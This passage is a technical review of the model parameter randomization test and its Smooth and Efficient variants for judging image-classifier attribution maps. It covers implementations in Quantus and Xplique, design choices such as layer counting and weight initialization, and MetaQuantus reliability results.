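The assumption has some support as an empirical tendency. *Fixing What Is Broken* reports that map complexity typically increased as more layers were randomized. Balduzzi and colleagues' theory of shattered gradients plausibly explains this in deep networks without skip connections, where the gradients of a newly initialized network resemble noise. Training may also concentrate a map on the object, so that its entropy is lower before randomization. It is therefore reasonable to expect entropy to rise for a gradient-based method on a deep image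 classifier. But this doesn't establish that a faithful method must show a rise, and it gives little indication of how large the rise should be.

For a deterministic attribution method, any nonzero score, even a negative one, proves that the map responds to the weights, because identical maps have identical entropies. A method with a score of −0.3 therefore passes the original pass/fail check, although the Efficient MPRT ranks it below a method with a score of 0. A score of exactly zero does not prove that the map ignores the weights, since the map may have changed but kept the same histogram. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the two maps directly, which requires no further attribution maps but brings back the pairwise comparison that the test was designed to avoid.

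## Implementations in explanation-evaluation toolkits

The definitions of these tests leave many implementation details open. Evaluation toolkits settle some of them by packaging a test as a function with adjustable settings. Quantus, an open-source library for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, includes the ordinary MPRT and both of Hedström and colleagues' variants. Xplique, a toolkit from DEEL, includes one version of the ordinary test, with a default that is much milder than the 2018 protocol.

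### Three tests in Quantus

Quantus implements the ordinary test in its MPRT class, which randomizes layers either cumulatively or one at a time. Users can choose the layer order and the similarity function. The SmoothMPRT and EfficientMPRT classes implement the two variants. Quantus' developers describe its metrics in a README file, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy.

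The README describes the Smooth MPRT as a comparison between the original model and the fully random one. In Hedström and colleagues' paper, the test measures similarity after each layer is randomized, which produces a curve. The average of that curve can be very different from its endpoint, which is what the README describes. In the earlier example of a method that depends only on the lowest four of 16 layers, the top-down average was 0.8 and the endpoint was 0.2. A study that reports a single Smooth MPRT score needs to specify whether it is an average or an endpoint.

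Quantus' developers warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified the library's implementations. This caution applies fully to the ordinary MPRT. It matters less for the two variants, because the four people who proposed them also co-wrote the eight-author paper that introduced Quantus. This overlap also means that agreement between the variants' code and their published definitions is not an independent check.

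Quantus has changed over time, and its developers ask users to note the release they used. Its tutorial on the full set of metrics, with log output from December 2022, still calls the ordinary test ModelParameterRandomisation and lists neither variant. The code for the variants' paper requires Quantus 0.5.0 or later according to its installation notes, but exactly 0.5.0 according to its requirements file. Version 0.5.0 is the safer choice for reproducing the paper's results.

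### Xplique's default

Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* computes the Spearman correlation between attribution maps from before and after partially randomizing the model. It returns the average correlation over all images, with lower values counting as better. To get a curve, the user has to run the metric several times, randomizing more layers each time.

By default, the metric starts at the output and randomizes the top 25 per cent of the layers. The user can choose another fraction, a number of layers or a named layer at which to stop, and can reverse the direction. The default random seed is 42, and the default batch size is 64 images.

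The default randomizes a quarter of the layers, so most layers stay as trained. In Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, VGG-16 has 23 layers, but seven of them (input, pooling and flattening) have no weights. A quarter of the 16 layers with weights is four, and a quarter of all 23 is five or six, of which only three or four have weights. Either way, at least 12 of the 13 convolutional layers keep their trained filters. However, the three dense layers at the top contain 89 per cent of VGG-16's parameters, so randomizing a quarter of the layers can still randomize most of the weights.

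Binder and colleagues' criticism of top-down randomization is strongest here, so a high correlation is not necessarily a fault. The default is better suited to finding methods that neglect the upper layers, such as LRP-z+. Randomizing the whole network is a better test of whether a map depends on the weights at all.

### Related functions in Captum and BEExAI

Captum, which supplies many of the attribution maps that Quantus evaluates, includes a metric called infidelity. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the change in output when a user-supplied function perturbs the input. It can't replace the MPRT because it doesn't change the model's weights, but an evaluator can build the MPRT around Captum fairly easily by computing maps for a trained model and for a copy with random weights.

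BEExAI, another evaluation toolkit, has a complexity function that comes closer to the Efficient MPRT. Its inputs include a trained model, a random model, the attributions for both, and a set of random attributions, which together allow a before-and-after comparison with a control. But BEExAI computes entropy from each feature's share of the total attribution, as DEEL does, and not from a histogram. It also divides the result by the number of features. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over 10 features gets $\ln(10)/10 = 0.23$, while an even spread over 100 gets 0.046. Scores are therefore not comparable across datasets with different numbers of features, although the division would cancel in a relative rise like that of the Efficient MPRT.

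The table compares the four main implementations. Settings attributed to "the paper" come from Hedström and colleagues' experiments and may differ from the software's defaults.

| | Quantus: MPRT | Quantus: SmoothMPRT | Quantus: EfficientMPRT | Xplique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers randomized | Cumulatively or one at a time | All (README); bottom-up, layer by layer (the paper) | All | Top 25% by default |
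| Maps compared | Original and each randomized state | Averages over noisy copies; 50 in the paper | Original and fully random | Original and one randomized state |
| Measure | User's choice; Spearman in the tutorial | Similarity; SSIM in the paper | Discrete entropy; 100 bins in the paper | Spearman |
| Normalization | Optional | Second-moment in the paper | Implicit in the histogram | No effect on ranks |
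| Better result | Lower similarity | Lower similarity | Larger rise | Lower correlation |

### A run on ResNet-18

Quantus' tutorial includes a small example of the ordinary test:

1. Load a ResNet-18 with its standard ImageNet weights, and 17 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels with their class labels.
2. Set the layer order to bottom-up, the similarity function to Spearman correlation, and normalization to "on".
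3. Give the test the model, the images, the labels and the name of an attribution method. The test has to compute new maps after each randomization, so it needs the method and not just a set of finished maps.
4. Run the test once for Saliency and once for Gradient.
5. Plot the two sets of similarities together.

The normalization setting makes no difference to Spearman correlation, but it would matter if the user switched to SSIM and changed nothing else.

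The call does not set a seed or specify whether to take absolute values, so both follow the library's defaults. Readers need to know the absolute-value setting to interpret the plot, because Saliency maps are already unsigned. If the test also takes the absolute value of the Gradient maps, the two methods differ in little more than how they combine the colour channels, and their curves should nearly coincide. If it keeps the signs, the run compares signed with unsigned attributions. Quantus prints a warning that normalization and absolute values may distort the information in an explanation, with advice to check the settings using get_params.

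Another problem is that some of the notebook's saved outputs must come from earlier runs, because several metrics list 20 scores although the notebook now loads 17 images. The MPRT plot may be one of these outputs, since its warnings come from Python 3.7 while more recently run cells used 3.9. This does little harm in a tutorial, but in a study it would mean that the settings shown might not be the ones that produced the figure.

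The same notebook runs the Random Logit Test, Quantus' version of the comparison between classes that Sixt and colleagues used. For Saliency, the SSIM between the map for the labelled class and the map for another class chosen at random averaged 0.52 over 20 images and ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. This is within the range that Sixt and colleagues found for methods that respond to the upper layers.

Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend including a random explanation as a control and using more than one metric. The control would reveal the noise problem in the ordinary MPRT.

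### What counts as a layer

Two evaluators who use the same implementation, release and settings carry out the same steps, but those steps may not mean the same thing for different networks.

ResNet-18 is named for its 18 weight layers, but the usual PyTorch version also has three small convolutions on its skip connections, which makes 21. It also has 20 batch-normalization layers with their own learned parameters, so a program that counts them separately goes through 41 steps. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, grouped the layers of Inception v3 into 17 blocks. How the layers are grouped does not affect the end of the curve, but an average over the steps gives more weight to the part of the network divided most finely.

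For batch normalization layers, an implementation also has to choose what to randomize. During training, each such layer keeps a running mean and variance of its inputs, and at test time it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. PyTorch stores these statistics separately from the learned parameters, so code that overwrites only the parameters keeps the trained network's statistics, which no longer fit the activations.

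Suppose a channel had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the trained network, and random filters now give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalizing with the old statistics produces values with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If these are normally distributed, only about 2 per cent are positive, and the following ReLU sets the rest to zero. A gradient map of such a network could be mostly blank, which would lower its entropy and its Efficient MPRT score.

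PyTorch's own reset method for batch-normalization layers avoids this by setting the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so half the values in the example stay positive. A third option is to recompute the statistics on real images, which would also restore the scale. All three procedures produce a "fully random" network, but their maps may be quite different.

### How to draw the new weights

The shape of the distribution made no difference in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, but its width may matter more, especially in networks without batch normalization.

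PyTorch by default draws the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives them a variance of $1/(3n)$. Let $q_l$ be the mean squared activation in layer $l$. Leaving biases aside, the weighted sum in the next layer has a mean square of $q_l/3$, and the ReLU removes half of that:

$$q_{l+1} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{3n}\cdot q_l = \frac{q_l}{6}$$

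After ten layers, the mean square has shrunk by a factor of about 60 million. With a weight variance of $2/n$, another common choice for ReLU networks, it would stay constant.

The similarity measures can handle maps with small values, since normalization restores their scale. But PyTorch draws the biases from the same range as the weights, and the biases do not shrink from layer to layer. In layers with 4,608 inputs per unit, as in the upper convolutional layers of VGG-16, they outweigh the contribution of the image after about five layers. The image then has little effect on which units are active in the upper layers. The gradients of such a network should shatter less than those of a network with the larger weights, so its maps should be less noisy. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that the choice of distribution could affect the noise that the Smooth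 MPRT is supposed to remove.

Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would avoid having to choose a distribution for the new weights, since it keeps the existing one. But it also keeps any unusual features of that distribution, such as a nonzero mean, so the result is less random than a fresh draw.

### Seeds, target classes and signs

A fixed seed makes a run reproducible, but it does not show how much the result depends on the particular random network. Testing more images does not show this either. If scores vary between random networks with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ and between images with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{img}}$, and the two sources are independent and additive, an average over $S$ seeds and the same $n$ images has the standard error

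$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma_{\text{net}} = 0.05$ and $\sigma_{\text{img}} = 0.2$, the error for one seed is about 0.07 with 17 images and 0.05 with 1000. Adding images cannot bring it below 0.05, but using five seeds with 1000 images reduces it to 0.023. Extra seeds are therefore a better use of computing time than extra images when methods differ by small margins.

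Another problem arises when code resets the random number generator to the same seed before each layer, because layers of the same shape then receive identical weights. This would happen to the four convolutional layers in ResNet-18's first stage. The weights no longer depend on training, but they violate the requirement in Balduzzi and colleagues' theory that weights be independent of each other.

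The target class should stay the same throughout a run. If the program instead explains whichever class the model currently ranks first, the map may change because the class has changed. Both toolkits let the user supply the classes, but the user has to choose between the correct label and the trained model's prediction, which differ for every misclassified image.

The user also has to decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. VGG-16 ends with logits in PyTorch's standard version and with probabilities in Keras's. The gradient of the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ is

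$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The subtraction removes whatever all the logits have in common. In a random network with nearly equal probabilities, the map shows how class $c$ differs from the average class. The same architecture and the same attribution method can therefore yield different maps in the two libraries, before and after randomization.

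Finally, signed correlations can cancel out in an average. With LRP-z+, for example, the upper layers can change little more than the scale and sign of the maps. Suppose an evaluator randomizes only those layers and starts the backward pass from the value of the logit. If random weights make the logit negative for half of the images, half the maps flip their signs. The flipped maps have rank correlations close to −1 with the originals and the rest have correlations close to 1, so the average is about 0. The method then appears perfectly sensitive to the weights, although its maps have kept their pattern. Taking absolute values would reveal this but would also hide real changes of sign. Plotting the individual correlations would reveal it and keep those changes visible.

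### Protocols in recent studies

The toolkits have not led researchers to agree on one protocol. The 2025 VXAI review lists all the versions described earlier under one entry, and two studies from 2026 use very different protocols. GNN-VIEW, which concerns graph neural networks, randomizes all the weights at once and repeats this with five seeds, which shows how much the result varies between random networks. Losing the layer-by-layer detail matters less for graph networks than for image classifiers, since graph networks usually have only a few layers.

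A study of scaling in vision models randomizes ten randomly chosen layers. This avoids favouring either end of the network, but ten layers is more than half of ResNet-18 and only about 7 per cent of ResNet-152. If the number is the same for every model, larger models keep a larger share of their trained weights, and their maps might change less for reasons unrelated to explanation quality. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing a single layer at either end was enough to reduce ResNet-18 to chance accuracy. Randomizing a fixed fraction of the layers, or reporting accuracy alongside similarity, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

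### Use of the revised tests

It is unclear how many researchers outside Hedström and colleagues' group use the Smooth or the Efficient MPRT. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository for the variants' paper has 25 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and one fork (a copy for further development). Quantus had 580 stars and 75 forks in early 2025. These figures don't measure use of the variants, because people can run them by installing Quantus without visiting the paper's repository, and most people who install Quantus may want it for other metrics.

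Some evidence suggests that uptake is limited. *Hidden Monotonicity*, *Playing the network backward* and *qZACH-ViT*, all from 2026, still directly compare maps from before and after randomization. Xplique's randomization metric also has no option for smoothing or entropy. This small sample does not rule out wider use elsewhere.

The computation that the Smooth MPRT requires may discourage people from using it, but this cannot explain a reluctance to use the Efficient MPRT. A more likely obstacle to using the Efficient MPRT is that its scores cannot be compared with the similarity scores in earlier papers.

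## How the reliability of the tests was measured

Researchers have no correct attribution maps to compare against, so they cannot check directly whether any version of the MPRT scores attribution methods correctly, but they can check whether it behaves consistently. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes validity from reliability. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which requires ground truth to establish. It is reliable if it gives similar results under similar conditions, and researchers can test this by changing the conditions slightly and running it again. Tests with the paper's software library, MetaQuantus, later provided the main evidence that the Smooth and Efficient MPRT are more reliable than the ordinary test.

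### Two kinds of perturbation, four scores

MetaQuantus perturbs either the images or the model's weights. A perturbation is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. A reliable metric should give almost the same scores after a minor perturbation and clearly different scores after a disruptive one.

For images, the perturbation is uniform random noise, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 in the minor case and between 0 and 1 in the disruptive case. For weights, the evaluator multiplies each weight by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a spread of 0.001 in the minor case or 2 in the disruptive case. The larger spread flips the sign of between a quarter and a third of the weights, depending on whether the 2 is a variance or a standard deviation. When the metric is a version of the MPRT, the evaluator perturbs the weights first, and the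 test then runs as usual on the perturbed network instead of the trained one.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Score a group of attribution methods on a set of images with the metric under examination.
2. Apply a minor perturbation, recompute the maps and the scores, and repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with disruptive perturbations.
4. Measure score consistency. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the scores before and after each perturbation, image by image. Its p-value is the probability of a shift at least this lopsided if the perturbation had no systematic effect. The p-value should be high after minor perturbations and low after disruptive ones.
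5. Measure rank consistency. After minor perturbations, this is the share of methods that keep their rank on each image. After disruptive ones, it is the share of scores that get worse.

The meta-consistency score (MC) is the plain average of the four results:

$$\text{MC} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(\bar{p}_{\text{minor}} + (1 - \bar{p}_{\text{disruptive}}) + R_{\text{minor}} + R_{\text{disruptive}}\Big)$$

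Here $\bar{p}$ is the average p-value and $R$ is the rank consistency. The evaluator computes MC once for perturbed images and once for perturbed weights, then averages the two.

### A small example

Suppose an evaluator scores two attribution methods, A and B, on five images, using a metric for which higher is better, and applies only one perturbation of each kind.

| Image | A: original | A: minor | A: disruptive | B: original | B: minor | B: disruptive |
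|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The minor perturbation changes A's scores by +0.01, −0.02, +0.03, −0.04 and +0.05. The Wilcoxon test ranks these changes by size, then adds up the ranks of the increases (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) and the decreases (2 + 4 = 6). The sums are close, so the p-value is high, at 0.81. B's changes also give a p-value of 0.81. The disruptive perturbation lowers all five of A's scores, which gives a p-value of 0.06, and four of B's, which gives 0.125. These two p-values average 0.09, which contributes 0.91 to the formula.

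The minor perturbation swaps the order of A and B on image 4 but not on the other four images, so the rank consistency is 0.8. After the disruptive perturbation, nine of the ten scores are lower, which gives 0.9. The meta-consistency score is the average of 0.81, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.90, or about 0.85.

The example also shows a weakness of using p-values. Suppose the minor perturbation had raised all ten scores by between 0.001 and 0.005. No ranks would change, so rank consistency would rise to 1. But because every score would shift in the same direction, the p-value would drop to 0.06, and MC would fall to 0.72 even though the scores had moved less. A p-value reflects how easily a shift can be detected much more than how large it is. With hundreds of images, even a negligible shift would produce a p-value near zero.

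### How to read the scale

An MC of 1 is almost unattainable. If a minor perturbation changes a metric's scores randomly, with no systematic shift, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. In the MetaQuantus paper's ImageNet results for ten metrics, 15 of the 20 values for this component lie between 0.45 and 0.60. A metric with 0.5 for this component and perfect values for the others would have an MC of about 0.88.

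A useless metric can also get an MC well above 0. Hedström and colleagues checked MetaQuantus with two deliberately useless metrics. One always returned the same scores, so it was perfectly stable but never reacted. Its four components were 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gave it an MC of 0.5. The other returned random scores from different distributions before and after perturbation, and its components averaged about 0.31. A real metric, Pointing-Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, got the same four component values as the constant metric when they perturbed the weights of a network trained on MNIST.

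An MC of 0.6 is therefore only a modest improvement on a metric that ignores its input.

### The sixteen settings

In their 2024 paper on the variants, Hedström and colleagues compared the three tests on four pairs of dataset and model, with four groups of attribution methods for each. They drew the groups at random:

- two methods: GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients
- three methods: Saliency, LRP-z+ and Input×Gradient
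- four methods: Gradient, GradCAM, LRP-ε and Guided Backpropagation
- five methods: Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, GradCAM, LRP-ε and Saliency

Each setting had three iterations of five perturbations. The table gives the average MC with its standard deviation, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Dataset and model | Methods | MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
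| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 0.594 ± 0.088 | 0.613 ± 0.119 | **0.625** ± 0.002 |
| | 3 | 0.653 ± 0.058 | 0.610 ± 0.083 | **0.717** ± 0.012 |
| | 4 | 0.617 ± 0.033 | 0.643 ± 0.005 | **0.677** ± 0.091 |
| | 5 | 0.647 ± 0.057 | **0.680** ± 0.023 | 0.626 ± 0.064 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 0.550 ± 0.030 | 0.608 ± 0.111 | **0.690** ± 0.051 |
| | 3 | 0.600 ± 0.048 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | **0.740** ± 0.036 |
| | 4 | 0.539 ± 0.019 | 0.555 ± 0.015 | **0.653** ± 0.046 |
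| | 5 | 0.597 ± 0.012 | **0.623** ± 0.004 | 0.618 ± 0.012 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2 | 0.576 ± 0.045 | **0.608** ± 0.042 | 0.577 ± 0.047 |
| | 3 | 0.691 ± 0.045 | 0.658 ± 0.054 | **0.709** ± 0.047 |
| | 4 | 0.673 ± 0.057 | **0.678** ± 0.050 | 0.646 ± 0.052 |
| | 5 | 0.639 ± 0.039 | **0.651** ± 0.050 | 0.628 ± 0.023 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2 | 0.523 ± 0.043 | 0.533 ± 0.060 | **0.548** ± 0.032 |
| | 3 | 0.650 ± 0.050 | 0.649 ± 0.051 | **0.651** ± 0.047 |
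| | 4 | 0.637 ± 0.053 | **0.688** ± 0.052 | 0.630 ± 0.041 |
| | 5 | 0.597 ± 0.043 | **0.613** ± 0.041 | 0.610 ± 0.039 |
| Mean | | 0.611 | 0.624 | **0.647** |

The Efficient MPRT is best in nine settings and the Smooth MPRT in the remaining seven. Hedström and colleagues call these results encouraging and conclude that the changes made the test more reliable, though they concede that the differences are not statistically significant in every setting.

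The advantage is small and uneven. The ordinary MPRT beats the Smooth MPRT in four settings and the Efficient MPRT in another four. All four of the Smooth MPRT's losses come from the group of three methods. The Efficient MPRT leads overall because of its results on the small LeNet networks, where it averages 0.668 against 0.600 for the ordinary test. On ImageNet the two are nearly equal, at 0.625 and 0.623, and the Smooth MPRT is slightly ahead at 0.635.

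The winner leads the runner-up by more than either one's standard deviation in only three of the 16 settings, all of them wins for the Efficient MPRT on LeNet. The standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three iterations, and in the first row they range from 0.002 to 0.119. Hedström and colleagues argue that overlapping scores are expected from such similar tests and do not require more repetitions. Similarity would explain the small gaps, but more repetitions are still the obvious way to find out which gaps are real.

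The choice of attribution methods also matters more than they suggest. They cite an experiment from the MetaQuantus paper in which changing the group of methods had little influence on MC, but the ten metrics compared there differ much more from each other than the versions of the MPRT do. Averaged over the four pairs of dataset and model, the Efficient MPRT scores 0.61 with the group of two and 0.70 with the group of three. This difference is more than twice its overall lead over the ordinary test, and that lead disappears with the group of five.

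### Sixteen settings are fewer than they seem

If all three tests were equally reliable and the settings were independent, the ordinary MPRT would come first about a third of the time. The chance that it would never come first in 16 settings would be $(2/3)^{16}$, or about 0.15 per cent. On this calculation, the fact that it never came first looks like strong evidence that the tests differ in reliability.

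The settings are not independent, because they share images, networks and attribution methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which tests a different metric, calls counting such overlapping results separately pseudoreplication. It covered 2000 combinations of dataset, model family and data split, but its statistical tests use only one averaged value per dataset.

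The same rule leaves three values here, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. A variant is still best on each, but if the tests were equally reliable, this would happen by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The rule is deliberately strict, and the calculation ignores the size of the gaps, some of which are large on MNIST. Even so, the number of settings adds much less support than it appears to.

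### Layer order was not part of the comparison

MetaQuantus requires one number per image, but randomizing a model layer by layer produces a curve. Hedström and colleagues therefore scored the ordinary and the Smooth MPRT only at full randomization, which they expected to help both tests. The order in which the layers were randomized makes no difference at that point, so the comparison provides no evidence for or against bottom-up randomization.

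It is also not entirely clear which similarity measure they used. Their description of this experiment mentions a correlation coefficient, but they used SSIM for the MPRT elsewhere in the paper. If they did use a correlation here, the results do not carry over directly to the SSIM curves in their other experiments.

### A stable test can be wrong

Meta-consistency cannot detect the most serious fault in the ordinary MPRT, its preference for noise, as long as that preference is stable, because a metric that always ranks random maps first is perfectly consistent in its rankings. The comparison also could not show whether the tests rank the random attribution control last, because none of the four groups of attribution methods included it.

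In the MetaQuantus paper's own benchmark on ImageNet, the ordinary MPRT, scored as an average rank correlation over the layers, had an MC of 0.697. It ranked second among ten metrics, 0.001 behind the leader, although Binder and colleagues had proved the year before that it favours random maps. The benchmark does not contradict that proof, because it measures reliability, and Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

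Another problem is that MetaQuantus requires scores to get worse after a disruptive perturbation. Disrupting the weights damages the model but need not make the attribution method less faithful. For a linear model, the Gradient method returns the exact weights, whatever they are. A valid measure of faithfulness should therefore give it equally high scores before and after the disruption, which MetaQuantus would count as a failure to react.

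Hedström and colleagues justify the requirement by imagining an ideal metric that already gives each method close to the highest possible score, so any change would make the score worse. They accept that this may not hold in practice and do not expect real metrics to score near 1 on this component. When they disrupted the weights, between 34 and 54 per cent of the ordinary MPRT's scores got worse, depending on the dataset, which is about what chance would produce or slightly below. This makes sense, because the test compares a map from the disrupted network with a map from a fully random one, and those two maps need not be more alike than the original pair.

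The Efficient MPRT may have a built-in advantage here. If disrupting the weights already makes the attribution map more complex, full randomization adds less complexity, so the score falls, as MetaQuantus requires. This would raise the test's MC whether or not it evaluates attribution methods correctly. This is an inference from the two definitions, and the averages in the table do not show how large the effect is.

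### Independent evaluations

Three of the four people who proposed the variants also co-wrote the MetaQuantus paper. They took some precautions against tailoring the comparison to their own tests. MetaQuantus was published before the 2024 comparison, and they kept its existing settings. Their code is public, so others can repeat the experiment. But the same group chose both the tests and the definition of a good test, and a replication with MetaQuantus would use the same definition.

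Later publications offer limited help. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers scene classification in remote-sensing images, uses the Efficient MPRT as one of its two randomization metrics. It describes such metrics as isolating the influence of what the model has learned, a claim about validity that the MC scores cannot support. *Unifying VXAI* classifies the MPRT as a measure of fidelity to the model. One of the five works it cites for the test is the paper that introduced the variants, and another, by Binder and colleagues, shares two authors with that paper. The review also finds that the field lacks standard evaluation protocols and agreement on which metrics are appropriate.

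*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tests its metric on null explanations and increasingly corrupted ones, and similar controls could make an evaluation of the MPRT more informative. An evaluator could mix growing amounts of random noise into a known method's maps and check whether the score gets steadily worse. The ordinary test should fail this check, because it gives noisier maps better scores. An evaluator could also use linear models to see whether a test ranks the correct map above a corrupted one.

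## Whether the revised tests change which methods are trusted

According to Binder and colleagues, both the 2018 paper and Sixt and colleagues suggested discarding attribution methods that perform poorly on the MPRT. This advice counted most against Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+, whose maps barely change under top-down randomization, and it favoured the plain Gradient method. The revised tests weaken this contrast, and one partly reverses it. Whether users should change which methods they trust depends on why the results differ and whether other kinds of evidence agree.

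### Verdicts by method

The table shows each test's results for seven attribution methods and the random attribution control. The top-down column combines the 2018 results with later runs, and the Smooth MPRT column gives the change from the ordinary bottom-up test. An empty cell means the papers contain no separate conclusion about that method.

| Method | Top-down MPRT | Bottom-up MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
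|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails, maps barely change | Much more sensitive | Hardly any change | Above Gradient and SmoothGrad |
| LRP-z+ | Maps barely change | Much more sensitive | Hardly any change | |
| LRP-ε | Keeps some structure | | | Below the random control in some settings |
| Gradient | Passes | | Worse | Below Guided Backpropagation |
| SmoothGrad | Ahead of Guided Backpropagation | | Worse | Below Guided Backpropagation, and below the random control in some settings |
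| Integrated Gradients | Mixed, passes on signed maps | | | |
| GradCAM | Passes, but with high SSIM | | | Below the random control in some settings |
| Random control | Near-perfect, by proof | Near-perfect, by proof | Near-perfect, by calculation | Lower than under the MPRT, but not always last |

Hedström and colleagues report that the maps of every method they tested changed to some degree when they randomized the model, so all the methods pass if the test is scored as pass/fail. This reverses the 2018 result for Guided Backpropagation. The revised tests only partly explain the reversal, because Sixt and colleagues had already found that a bug caused the perfectly constant maps of 2018.

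A pass of this kind is also easy to get. A method whose maps had an SSIM of 0.99 with the original maps after randomization would pass, and so would a random number generator, since it never produces the same map twice. SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP use random sampling, so their maps can differ between two runs on the same trained model. For these methods, an evaluator has to fix the random draws or show that the maps change more after the model is randomized than between runs on the trained model.

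### How the rankings shift

Hedström and colleagues ranked ten attribution methods and the random control separately with the ordinary MPRT and the Efficient MPRT. They did this for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for LeNet on MNIST. The two tests produced very different rankings. Guided Backpropagation, which ranked below Gradient and SmoothGrad in the 2018 paper, ranked above both under the Efficient MPRT.

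This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Efficient MPRT score is biased towards maps with low initial entropy. A clean map whose entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.4 scores 0.20, while a speckled map whose entropy rises from 3.2 to 3.8 scores 0.19, despite the larger increase. Guided Backpropagation produces clean maps and Gradient produces speckled ones, so at least part of the reversal could come from the difference in initial entropy. Reporting the two entropies separately for each method would show how large this effect is.

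The margins between methods were also small, which a ranking doesn't show. A method can move several places because of a score difference that might disappear with a new set of random weights.

The random control did worse under the Efficient MPRT than under the ordinary test in every setting, which is an improvement. But LRP-ε, GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked below the control in some settings, again by small margins. The control scores almost zero, so if the ranks follow average scores, the maps of any method ranked below it must have become slightly simpler on average after randomization.

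A few blank maps could be enough to cause this for GradCAM, since each scores −1. If randomization blanked one map in twenty, the blank maps would cancel an average rise of about 5 per cent in the others.

The result for LRP-ε is harder to explain, because the method is nearly identical to Input×Gradient and should rank next to it. Hedström and colleagues list LRP-ε, but not Input×Gradient, among the methods that fell below the control. Either the two implementations differ in some detail, or the margins are so narrow that such similar methods can fall on different sides of the control. In both cases, ranking below the control is not a good reason to reject a method.

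Results from the Smooth MPRT support the claim that noise had made the gradient-based methods look better than they are, but the results do not show that these methods are worse than the others.

### Evidence from covering parts of the image

The main outside evidence against the 2018 ranking is the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, in which Guided Backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient-based methods. They call the test complementary to the MPRT because it progressively corrupts the image instead of the model.

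The patches were square, with sides of 8 or 15 pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 30 patches cover at most 4 per cent of the area at the smaller size and 13 per cent at the larger, so the test is limited to the regions that a map ranks highest. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less unnatural than it would with random patches, though still partly implausible.

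Blurring may also favour maps that highlight edges, because it destroys much of the content of a patch full of edges but barely changes a patch of clear sky. An edge map could therefore do fairly well without depending on the model at all, and Guided Backpropagation maps closely resemble an edge detector's output. An edge detector would have been a useful control, but the comparison included only gradient-based methods, Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

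The plain Gradient method has another disadvantage. If the class score $S$ is roughly linear near the image, replacing the pixels $x_i$ in a patch $P$ with blurred values $b_i$ lowers the score by about

$$\sum_{i \in P} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - b_i)$$

A Gradient map contains only the derivatives, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The effect of blurring also depends on how much the pixel changes. Gradient can therefore get a poor result because it measures something different, even if its map is correct.

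*Hidden Monotonicity* separately compares attribution methods on 566 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. It uses pixel flipping, which replaces 112 pixels at a time with the image's mean value, from highest attribution to lowest. The score is the area under the curve of the drop in the class's logit over the first 20 per cent of pixels, so higher is better. The table gives some of the results. GradCAM++ is a variant of GradCAM, LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the object mask is the object's true outline.

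| Map | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.302 | 1.757 |
| LRP-γ | 1.918 | 1.737 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.851 | 1.226 |
| Random numbers | 1.585 | 1.067 |
| GradCAM++ | 1.245 | 0.838 |
| Object mask | 1.054 | 0.739 |

Guided Backpropagation again beat Integrated Gradients. On VGG16, Guided Backpropagation had an advantage because the paper used validation images to select the layer for its maps, while Integrated Gradients was applied to the input itself. But the relative gap was even wider on ResNet18, where both methods used the first convolutional layer.

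But random maps did better than a mask of the object's true outline, which shows how serious the problem of implausible images can be. Random maps scatter grey dots over the whole picture and probably disrupt its texture everywhere. The mask gives every pixel of the object the same score, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order, and removing one compact part may leave the rest of the object recognizable. Binder and colleagues' larger, blurred patches should reduce this effect, but occlusion tests clearly have their own problem with random maps, so their results can cast doubt on the 2018 ranking but can't replace it.

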